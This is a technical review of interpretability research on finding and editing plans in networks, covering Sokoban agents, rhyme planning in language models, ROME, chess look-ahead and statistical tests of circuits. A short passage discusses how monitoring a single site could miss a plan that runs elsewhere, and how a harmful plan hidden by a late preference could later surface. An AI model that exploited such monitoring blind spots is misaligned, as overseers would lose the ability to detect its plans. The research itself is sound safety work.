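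This shows that the agent depends on the information stored in the path channels, but not that this information is a route. The evidence that it is a route comes from when the channels become active. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other, a long-term channel for the second push becomes active well before the first push, and the corresponding short-term channel becomes active only after it. A site that held only the next move would not be expected to represent the second push so early.

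Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels in 10,000 game situations to make the agent choose a different move from the one it was about to make.

| What the experimenters edited | Success at changing the next move |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next move at every square | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
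| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Probe vectors for boxes | 82.5% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Probe vectors for the agent | 20.7% |

An investigator who ranked the sites by this score would wrongly pick the next-move channels, which come last in the chain. The path channels feed the channels for the agent's own square, which feed the channels that spread the move over the whole board, and the final part of the network reads the move from there. An edit at the end of the chain nearly always works because it overrides the route held in the path channels. But it doesn't change that route, and the agent would presumably return to it on the next step if the board still allowed.

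In Sokoban, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so changing a single move can alter everything that follows without changing the plan. A lasting change in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the plan has changed. The experimenter also has to check that the new course leads where the edit was supposed to send it. Bush and colleagues did this by requiring the agent to solve the level along one particular route.

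The two papers seem to disagree about probe vectors for the agent's path, which succeeded in at least 90 per cent of Bush and colleagues' levels but in only 20.7 per cent of Taufeeque and colleagues' situations. The tests differ in difficulty, because Bush and colleagues repeated their edit in levels that already contained a workable alternative, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent choose a different move in ordinary play. The agent is often pushing a box in ordinary play, and the channels for its own path then have little influence. Taufeeque and colleagues also give this as the reason for the agent path channels' low score.

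Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a representation that predicts the agent's moves but does not cause them, because a probe also puts weight on channels that merely correlate with the route. Their results support this for the agent's path. For boxes, the two figures are 82.5 and 86.3 per cent, each with an error margin of more than two points, so the probe vectors and the path channels may work equally well.

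### Changing how the agent makes its plans

Because Taufeeque and colleagues could read routes from single channels, they could also follow the weights connecting those channels. Routes begin as short segments next to boxes and targets. Weights called plan extension kernels lengthen the segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along a route until it disappears. Where two routes leave the same square, the channels for the two directions suppress each other, and the stronger one remains active.

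This account predicts the result of edits to the planning process itself. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally suppresses the other within a couple of steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels for boxes, both routes stayed active. In another experiment, they multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, and an agent trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level. Both edits change every plan the agent makes rather than inserting a particular route, so judging them properly would take many levels.

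The agent's preference for short routes is harder to edit because the path channels don't store it as a number. Each step slightly reduces the agent's reward in training, yet the activations don't weaken on longer routes. The agent usually chooses a short route because its two ends meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

An edit to the goal would have to move a target, most obviously by changing the channels that mark targets. That change would have to compete with the current image, because the network receives the image in every layer at every tick and new route segments start from the targets in it. Before the Sokoban work, Mini and colleagues (2023) had tried to control an agent through its goal in a simpler setting, using a maze-solving network, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

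### A new rhyme in a line that does not prepare for it

In the couplet task, the whole course of action is the second line. Hanna and Ameisen edited the rhyme in Qwen-3 models and then checked whether the words before it fit the new rhyme. They started with 985 first lines that the 32-billion-parameter model had written on 43 topics. Given these lines, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent if matching vowels also count.

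Qwen-3 represents a rhyme in parts. For "-ayed", one group of features responds to the vowel and another to the final "d". Hanna and Ameisen found these features with a rule based on the short word fragments that activate them most. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added the features of a different rhyme, taken from another couplet, at seven times their usual strength. The rule misses many relevant features, so the edit was probably incomplete.

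In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, about 40 per cent of the new lines ended in the new rhyme, and up to 60 per cent matched its vowel. This is a respectable result given a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent, and it shows that these features help determine a word written several tokens later.

Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from both the original second line and the edited one, and had the model supply the missing word while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the edited line led up to that rhyme, the model should have done better with the edited line than with the original. It did about equally well with both. When they gave the model the edited line without steering, it returned to the old rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. The edit had changed the middle of the line as well as its ending, but the new words did not seem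 to lead up to the new rhyme.

Their test could still miss a modest amount of preparation. Strong steering may force the new sound onto almost any line, which would hide a small advantage of the edited line. Many lines can also end in several different rhymes without sounding odd. The results for the two largest models leaned slightly in the direction expected from planning. The finding is therefore evidence against strong backward planning, but it doesn't rule out a weaker form.

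When Hanna and Ameisen edited features for single words, the models showed some preparation for those words. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a word such as "night" that was active before the model wrote the word. Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while the models continued 100 openings of children's stories. The larger models often wrote the word, and sometimes a phrase that leads up to it, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". Few outputs made sense, contained the word and prepared for it, and the effect depended on the strength of the steering. The models seem to use these features to plan a phrase rather than a whole line.

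### Judging a line with the rhyme removed

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler edit and a different test. They used a language model to help write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families. They averaged the activations from 85 of the lines in each family and, like Ma and Rui, steered with the difference between two families' averages, at a single token. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using the layer and position where steering worked best in each.

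In most models, the edited lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unedited lines ended in the right one. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. The result for Gemma-3-27B agrees with Ma and Rui's finding.

To test whether the earlier words of a line prepare for its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model finish what was left. For example, they cut "trick", which rhymed with "brick", from the end of "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Without the first line, the model has nothing to rhyme with, so an "-ick" word should appear more often than usual only if the remaining words lead to it. In all 23 models, the original rhyme family came back more often than chance. In lines written after steering toward a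 new rhyme family, the new family came back about as often as the original one did in unsteered lines.

Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so their different conclusions must come partly from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering in place when they compared the two lines, which gave the model another source for the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed every source except the line itself, so their test should detect weaker preparation. Their edit was also more complete, because an average of whole activations includes rhyme information that a rule for finding features would miss.

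But lines that share a rhyme may also share a subject. "Light", "night" and "bright" all concern light and dark, so the steering vector for "-ight" may encode that subject as well as the sound. One of the steered lines reads "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" suggest "light" even without a rhyme to complete, so a model steered only toward the subject could write this line and pass the test. Steering with a vector for the subject alone would show how much of the effect is due to the sound.

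The two sets of results are compatible if these models prepare mostly for the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen saw preparation in short phrases. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the rhyme information usually affects word choice only towards the end of the second line. That is still backward planning, but it is much more limited than composing a line around its ending, as Haiku appeared to do with "rabbit".

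### From "night" to "light", and from three keys to one

Maar and colleagues also tried a stricter test, replacing one word with another from the same rhyme family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 20 couplets ending in "night" and 20 ending in "light", with first lines that strongly suggest the word. They kept only the first lines after which the model chose the intended word at least 80 per cent of the time. They used the remaining handful for each word to calculate a steering vector at the line break.

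They then added the vector after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and sampled 500 endings. The vector changed the probability of a word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma-3-27B. The larger model therefore seems to store something besides the sound at the line break. This may be the planned word or only the subject, because first lines that suggest "night" are likely to be about different things from those that suggest "light". The experiment used one test line and a vector built from very few lines, so it is a promising pilot, worth repeating with subjects matched across the two words.

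A small counting experiment shows the difference between a plan and an output signal more clearly. Maar and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The model continued "Now there" with "are 3". The verb depends on a number the model has not yet written. The researchers steered at the question mark between questions whose answer is 1 and questions whose answer is 3, and tested ten of each.

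When the right answer was 1, steering produced "are" in 52.8 per cent of cases but never produced "3". The edit changed the verb but not the number it was meant to change, as an edit to an output signal would. When the right answer was 3, steering changed the verb in 9.4 per cent of cases and the number in 9.0 per cent. On the question about the keys, it changed the verb in 93 per cent of cases and the number in 58 per cent. If that question was among the ten, it accounts for nearly all of the changed verbs.

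The new verb could also have caused the new number, since a model that has written "is" may infer "1" from the grammar. Maar and colleagues ruled this out by putting "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". So in at least some cases, the edit reached a representation of the answer that influences both the verb and the number. The same method appears to have changed a plan in one direction and only a verb in the other, which the experimenters could distinguish because they recorded both words.

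In all 23 models, Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern for nouns such as "an eye" and "a heart", in which steering changed the article as well as the noun. Hanna and Ameisen had less success in Qwen-3, where steering on the features for a planned noun often produced the noun but seldom the matching article.

### Two sets of heads for two parts of the route

Maar and colleagues looked for the attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry an edit at the line break to the second line. They steered at the line break in layer 27, stored the outputs of head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31, and inserted these outputs into a run without steering. In four couplets, this recovered between 59 and 93 per cent of the steering effect on the model's preference between the old continuation and the new one, though in one of the four the model still preferred the old continuation.

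Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. The information they copy influences the next word only at certain points, when MLPs in layers 30 to 39 turn it into a preference for particular words.

Ma and Rui's five heads in Gemma-3-27B are heads 4 and 5 in layer 30 and heads 14, 15 and 29 in layer 28. None of them matches either of Maar and colleagues' two, but head numbers don't correspond between different models. The two sets also do different jobs. Ma and Rui's heads move the rhyme from the last word to the line break, while Maar and colleagues' heads read it from both positions as the model writes the second line. Together they suggest what a complete route might look like, but nobody has yet traced both halves in one model.

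Maar and colleagues also ran an experiment on Gemma-3-27B that bears on Ma and Rui's open question of whether the model uses the line break in a normal run. They blocked the model's attention to the last word, the line break, or both, without inserting anything. The model could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked. It still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme when only one was blocked, whichever one it was, though it prepared best when neither was.

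The model could therefore rhyme using the information at the line break when access to the last word was blocked, with no activation patched in from another prompt. This makes sense only if the last word was still accessible from the line break, so the block presumably applied to the words of the second line. This is good evidence that the model can use the information at the line break in a normal run, though it doesn't show how much the model relies on it when both positions are available. Removing the rhyme from the line break alone would probably leave the couplet rhyming, because the model can still get the sound from "fright".

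## Why a correct location can fail as an edit target, and a wrong one succeed

People who edit networks can't safely assume that finding where a network holds something tells them where to change it, or that a successful edit proves they had found the right place, though both assumptions are common.

### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

The best-known test uses ROME, a 2022 editing method that slightly changes the weights of one MLP layer to give a language model a new answer to a factual prompt. Its developers chose the layer by causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts the subject of a prompt with noise and restores a few layers at a time. The early layers had the largest effects on average, so ROME edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

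Individual facts can differ from the average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and found that many seem to sit outside the layers that ROME and a related method edit. They then asked whether an edit works better in the layers where tracing locates that particular fact. They compared two quantities:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

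rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

In the first, p is the probability of the true answer. In the second, it is the probability of the false answer that the edit should install. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. If tracing were a good guide, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should have been the easiest to edit there.

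Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score from the layer edited, the tracing effect, or both. Each regression's R² is the share of the variation in scores that it explains.

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1 per cent of the variation in ROME's scores. One objection is that little variation was left to explain. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average in every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest.

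Hase and colleagues largely answered this objection with further experiments, in which they tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In some combinations of method and task, the layer explained much less of the variation, but tracing still added little. For example, when ROME had to install the answer that the model gives to a noised prompt, the layer explained 29.4 per cent of the variation and tracing added 1.5 points. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the true answer to a noised prompt. The results were similar for the 74 facts that tracing had placed in only a few layers.

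Hase and colleagues propose that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where activations carry the fact during a run, while editing tests where a change in the weights would alter the answer. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong edit in one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. They leave this hypothesis to later work.

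The result applies only partly to plans. Weights store facts permanently, but a plan for "night" exists only while the model is writing that couplet, so ROME would have no stored plan to rewrite. Most edits to plans change activations instead. Activation patching does the same, so a patch that redirects the rhyme at the line break is already a successful edit. The result does apply if someone wants to permanently stop the model from forming a certain kind of plan. Knowing that patches work best after layer 33 would then be little help in choosing which layer's weights to change.

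Tracing may help more in choosing a token position than in choosing a layer. It identified the last token of the subject as important, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. To test whether localization helps in choosing a layer, an editor can try the same edit in several layers and check, for each prompt, whether it works best where the patch had the most effect. If it doesn't, the editor should instead choose the layer where edits work best on separate prompts.

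### Edits that work at randomly chosen sites

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the reverse assumption. They started from an earlier method that makes Alpaca-7B, a small language model, answer more truthfully. The method trains a probe on each of 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds to each of these heads the average difference between its activations on true and false answers.

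Wang and Veitch made the same kind of edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the selected heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the comparison favoured the selected heads, because the probes and the edits came from the same activations. Where a probe finds little difference between true and false answers, the average difference may be mostly noise, so an edit based on it would be poor even if a better one existed.

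They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set. In each layer, it adds

⟨a, o⟩ Σ W_h b_h, summed over the chosen heads h,

to the residual stream. Here, o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, b_h is the vector added to head h, and W_h is the matrix through which that head writes to the residual stream. The number ⟨a, o⟩ sets the strength of the edit for the current token. Training adjusts a and b_h to make true answers more likely relative to false ones.

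With this kind of edit, the 16 selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. The random sets that had failed before often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then trained edits for 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these edits matched the fine-tuned model, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

A successful edit is stronger evidence for a location when the same procedure rarely works elsewhere. Suppose that an edit at the true site always succeeds, and that one at a random site succeeds in 5 of 24 cases. A success then multiplies the odds that a site is the true one by 24/5, or about 5. The factor would be 100 if edits at random sites succeeded once in a hundred times, and 1, meaning no evidence, if they always succeeded. Wang and Veitch conclude that edits by themselves cannot provide evidence for localization, which is right if nobody has measured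 the success rate at other sites, but an edit can be good evidence once that rate is known.

The result for single heads also has a limitation. The edit, as described, writes through one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so it could use information that the chosen head doesn't carry. A stricter version would calculate the strength from that head alone.

The problem is most serious for trained edits. Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B with the model's own activations, and patches at the comma or in random heads had almost no effect. The success of their patches at the line break is therefore much stronger evidence than success with a trained edit of the same size would have been. Distributed alignment search has more freedom because it learns which subspace to edit, so a high score for a "plan" subspace means little until the researcher has run the same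 search at random sites. Testing random vectors at the same site can't replace this control, because it shows only that the direction of the edit matters.

Location also matters more for monitoring a plan than for changing a behaviour. An edit only has to change the behaviour, but monitoring a single site works only if the plan passes through it. Otherwise the network could follow another plan while the activations at that site looked normal.

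### A plan held in more than one place

An edit can also fail at a site that does hold the plan, because the network has the same information elsewhere. Backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, are one example. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspect something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

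The model had to navigate text mazes with one token for each square. For each move, it reasoned and then chose up, down, left or right. A probe on a middle layer recovered a map of the maze with about 70 per cent of squares correct. Another probe predicted the next move after the reasoning with 66 per cent accuracy.

To test whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 mazes that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. No move was optimal in both mazes, and the model chose an optimal move in each. They patched the residual stream at four groups of tokens: the whole maze, only the changed squares, the tokens just before the reasoning, and the tokens just after it.

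Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the move in 456 runs, while patching all layers at once always changed it. If the single-layer runs were independent, their true success rate is probably below 0.7 per cent. In a control where both mazes called for the same move, the model kept that move in all 144 runs, so the patches weren't simply damaging the model. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across layers.

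The success of the all-layer patches is weak evidence about where the plan is located. The paper's main text reports that they worked only at the maze tokens or at the token just before the move. At that last token, the final layer's vector determines what the model writes next, so replacing it copies the other run's answer, however the model found it. Patching every layer at every maze token hides the original maze from all later tokens, which is almost the same as giving the model the other prompt. Either patch should work in any transformer that can solve the maze.

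The failures are more informative, though they don't clearly point to a spread across layers. Maze tokens can attend only to earlier text, which is presumably the same in both prompts, so once an experimenter has replaced all the maze tokens' vectors after layer 7, the remaining layers should process those tokens exactly as in the source run. This patch therefore differs from the all-layer patch only in the first seven layers. If the experiment worked as described, the necessary information from the maze must reach later tokens in those early layers. Patching the maze in each of the first seven layers separately would test this.

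Patches at the tokens around the reasoning may fail for a simpler reason. Later tokens can still attend to the original maze, so they have another source of information, as Gemma-3-27B does for its rhymes.

Redundancy is a likely explanation when sites have no effect separately but a large effect together. The next step is to find the smallest set that works, by adding layers and positions one at a time and then removing those that make no difference. Random sets of the same size should serve as a control, and the token that directly produces the answer should be left out. Recording the scores of all possible moves, not only the chosen one, also helps. Arghal and colleagues describe establishing causal links in GPT-OSS-20B as an open challenge.

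### A correct plan that the network overrules

A chess network can work out the right move and still play another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the logit lens to the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. The logit lens shows what a network would output if its computation stopped at an earlier layer. For Leela, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the part of the network that chooses moves.

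In many puzzles, the best move ranked first in some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played.

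The intermediate layers may solve these puzzles by luck, because they tend to favour aggressive moves and such moves often work in puzzles. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87 per cent involve a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead. Patching the target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. They also cut the single connection in head L12H12 that links this square to the target of the first move. In 61.6 per cent of forgotten puzzles, cutting this connection had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. In one example, cutting it lowered the probability of the right move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

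These results show that look-ahead still affects the network's preferences, but not that it accounts for every intermediate solution. Sandmann and colleagues selected forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the network still ranked the right move first in the second-to-last layer. Cutting the connection removed the move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. In the rest, other look-ahead heads or simpler preferences must have been enough to keep it first.

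After the last attention step, the network still solved 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, so in most cases the final MLP must switch the output to a wrong move. The network usually ended up choosing a quiet move, even though it estimated its winning chances as higher after the correct move in 97 per cent of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they calculated which direction in the activations would make its chosen moves reduce the opponent's threats more, then pushed the second-to-last layer's activations the opposite way. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Pushing in random directions worked less well.

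The steering probably does more than release moves the network has already found. In the ordinary set, it also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before steering. The right move may have been a close second in those puzzles, or the steering may have favoured aggressive moves in general, which would help in puzzles regardless of what the network had computed. Sandmann and colleagues show that weakening the preference for safety changes the outcome, but they don't identify the mechanism that implements that preference.

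Someone who edits only the plan could therefore change it successfully without changing the move. In a forgotten puzzle, the correct line is already present, and inserting it again might not overcome the preference for safety. The editor might then wrongly conclude that the site doesn't hold the plan. Removing the final layer isn't a good solution, because the network plays much worse without it. Steering against the preference in every position also causes problems, including 129 new failures.

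The opposite case is more worrying for safety. A network might form a harmful plan that a late preference normally suppresses. Its behaviour would look acceptable, so an editor who judges success only by behaviour would miss the plan. The plan could then take effect if further training or an unusual input weakened that preference. Sandmann and colleagues likewise warn that capabilities hidden in a network's computations may surface in unfamiliar or adversarial conditions.

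Later layers may be overriding the plan if an intermediate layer favours the planned action but the output doesn't, or if a patch reliably changes the odds of an action but seldom changes the choice. An experimenter can then compare four conditions: no edit, the plan edit alone, steering against the late preference alone, and both. If the planned action appears only with both, the plan edit works but isn't enough. If steering alone produces it, the network already had the plan or reached the action in another way.

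### Edits that push activations out of their normal range

All these experiments assume that the edited network still works as it normally does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show why this assumption can fail even when every number in the edited vector comes from a real run. Suppose a site has two numbers and its normal states fill a circle of radius r. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre, so it falls outside the circle. They prove that, in general, such swaps are guaranteed to stay within the normal range only if the numbers can vary independently of one another.

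They also found such departures in practice. In language models, they compared edited states with normal ones for three methods: adding an average difference, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping subspaces with a version of distributed alignment search. In all three, the edited states differed from normal states more than normal states differed from each other. Other edits to plans may cause larger departures. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, multiplied some features by as much as 15.

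An edit that pushes activations outside their normal range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. If W is the next weight matrix and v is the abnormal part of the edit, then v has no effect on the result of that step when Wv = 0. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive or negative, an unusually large positive value does no harm.

Grant and colleagues built a small network that shows how an edit can mislead. Its three neurons receive four numbers and set any negative result to zero. The network answers "A" if the sum of their outputs is positive and "B" otherwise. The normal states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. The edit adds the average difference between the A and B states to each B state.

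| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, but the first works only through neuron 3, which is never active in a normal state. Its success therefore doesn't show how the network represents A. Makelov and colleagues found similarly misleading dormant pathways with distributed alignment search.

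The average of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is no safer. With the same weights, all three neurons output zero, so the network would answer B. An average can therefore be unlike any of the states that went into it. This is a reason to be cautious about steering vectors built from the average activations of a rhyme family, although a successful change of rhyme shows that they at least affect the intended behaviour.

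An edit can also seem harmless in one context and cause errors in another. Grant and colleagues extended their network with a third answer, C, which becomes more likely as a separate context value rises. After the edit to the first B state, the network switches to C once this value exceeds 0.75, whereas in normal states it never gives C below 1. Tests that use only low context values would miss the problem. Likewise, an edit that replaces "night" with "light" in couplets might affect how the model continues a very different text.

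The remedy they propose is to train the intervention to produce more normal states. Suppose that a swap should give one variable the value u and leave another at w. The experimenter collects normal states in which the variables already have these values, and averages them to obtain a target t. If h′ is the edited state, training adds the penalty

½‖h′ − t‖² − ½ cos(h′, t)

to the usual loss. The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction.

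In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to normal ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task, Grant and colleagues trained with the penalty alone and applied it only to the relevant directions. The distance from the normal states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The new alignments also worked better on groups of answers not used in training. Across 30 alignments, this distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on those groups. The result suggests that an intervention can be poor even when its accuracy on familiar examples is high, though the task was very simple.

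Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller departures reduce the risk but don't remove it. The penalty also requires normal states with the right combination of values, which can be hard to find for a plan. Lindsey and colleagues' "green" edit could make a couplet end in "green" even when that word didn't rhyme with the first line, a combination the model might never produce without the edit. Some edits are useful because they create combinations the network doesn't normally produce, so an experimenter can't reject every unusual state.

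Warning signs include an edit that works only at high strength, neurons or features that become active only after the edit, and success that disappears in new contexts. To check whether the unusual part of an edit matters, Grant and colleagues suggest finding the normal states closest to the edited one, fitting a flat surface through them, and taking the difference between the edited state and its nearest point on that surface. If adding this difference to many normal states never changes the output, the difference is probably harmless. They warn that the check is approximate and can miss effects that depend on context.

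Another useful check is to run the network from the nearest point on the surface. If the new plan still appears, the edit doesn't need the unusual part to work. If the plan disappears, as it does in the small network, the edit may still control behaviour, but its success is poor evidence about how the network normally plans.

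## Judging the combined evidence: samples, held-out tests and rival circuits

Someone deciding whether to edit a claimed plan usually sees the best results, such as the layer where patching worked or the circuit with the highest score. They can judge those results better if they know how many alternatives the researchers tried and whether a different explanation would have scored as well.

### The best of 124 sites

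Testing two token positions at every layer of a 62-layer model produces 124 scores, one per site, and the highest is probably partly due to luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that no site has any effect but 10 per cent of lines rhyme with the source word by accident. If 20 lines are sampled per site, a typical site will produce two such rhymes. Each site has only a 1.1 per cent chance of producing six or more, but the chance that at least one of the 124 does so is 1 − 0.989^124, or about 75 per cent.

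A held-out set corrects this. The experimenter uses the first lines only to choose the site, then tests that site with new lines sampled from new prompts and reports the new score.

| Invented case, 20 lines per site | True rate at each site | Average best score in the search | Average score of the chosen site on held-out lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 sites, none of which works | 10% | 30% | 10% |
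| 10 sites, all of which work equally well | 50% | 67% | 50% |

In the case with ten working sites, the chosen site does work, but the search makes its effect look larger than it is. The figures assume that results vary independently between sites, and the bias is smaller if they rise and fall together.

Ma and Rui sampled 100 lines per site, so luck affects their scores less. If 7 per cent of lines rhymed by accident, the best of 124 ineffective sites would score about 14 per cent on average, far below the 63 per cent they measured at layer 33. Picking the best site may have raised that figure a little, but it can't explain the effect. The 67 per cent they got from patching all layers doesn't have this bias, because they had no layer to choose.

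A large search can find effects that aren't real, as a well-known neuroscience study showed. Bennett, Miller and Wolford (2009) scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity, which vanished once they corrected for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites their study.

One such correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of sites scanned, as Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends. For scores between 0 and 1, the number of independent tests that guarantees a margin of ε with error probability δ is

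n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, a site chosen in advance needs 185 tests. With 124 sites, the allowed probability of error for each site, δ, falls to 0.05/124, and each site needs 426 tests. The formula also assumes that the experimenter fixes the number of tests, n, beforehand. Checking every hundred tests and stopping when the result looks good makes false positives more likely, so Asiaee also provides intervals that stay valid however often the experimenter checks the results.

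### A hundred lines from five prompts

Independent tests are harder to get than samples. Lines that continue the same prompt share its subject and rhyme, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between lines from the same prompt pair, then k pairs with m lines each are worth about

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent lines. With an invented correlation of 0.2, five pairs with 20 lines each are worth about 21. Sampling 1,000 lines from each pair raises this only to 25, whereas 50 pairs with two lines each are worth 83. More prompts therefore help much more than more samples.

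Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's causal effect varies widely between inputs. Small changes to the data or settings then produced very different circuits.

### Choosing what to hold out

New prompts are a weak test if they closely resemble the old ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, provides one set of prompts for finding a circuit or variable, one for tuning the method and two for testing, one of which participants can't see. For sentences like those about John and Mary, the hidden set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test data.

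The held-out score should also measure what the editor cares about. Researchers often rank circuits by faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that this ranking can favour the circuit that behaves worse on held-out prompts, even when both circuits are the same size and come from the same method. In one group of comparisons where the ranking was wrong, the higher-ranked circuit performed 11.75 percentage points worse on average.

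Scores also depend on how severe the interventions are. Asiaee halved one layer of a digit-recognition network, from 512 units to 256, and compared the two versions after swapping activations between images. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, one compressed version gave the same answer as the original 99 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, agreement fell to 69 per cent. A claim that a site or circuit is "99 per cent faithful" therefore needs a description of the swaps used to test it.

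### Formal tests of published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned common claims about circuits into statistical tests. They examined four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers. One continues repeated sequences (induction), one picks the right name in sentences about John and Mary, one completes a date with a later year, and one predicts the next argument in Python documentation. They also examined two transformers compiled from short programs, whose correct circuits they knew.

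In the sufficiency test, each circuit ran with the rest of the model's activations replaced, and it passed if it was more faithful than at least 90 of 100 random circuits. The circuits for names and dates did better than random circuits 90 per cent as large as the whole model, and the other two did better than random circuits 30 per cent as large, so none of the four is an arbitrary piece of the network.

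Three stricter tests compare each circuit with an ideal one.

| Test | What an ideal circuit would do | Induction | Names | Dates | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outperform the full model on about half of the prompts | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Leave nothing behind that tracks the model's performance when removed | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Contain no superfluous connections | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

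Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. It is unclear whether the documentation circuit is minimal, because Shi and colleagues list it as minimal in their main results but say in their appendix that only the induction and compiled circuits are.

The minimality test removes one connection at a time and compares the effect with that of removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit. A connection that matters no more than these random ones is unnecessary. About half of the connections in the dates circuit and a fifth of those in the names circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

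Editing a circuit that isn't minimal changes more of the network than necessary and may disturb other behaviour. If a circuit fails the independence test, task information remains elsewhere in the network, so deleting a plan from the circuit might not delete it from the model.

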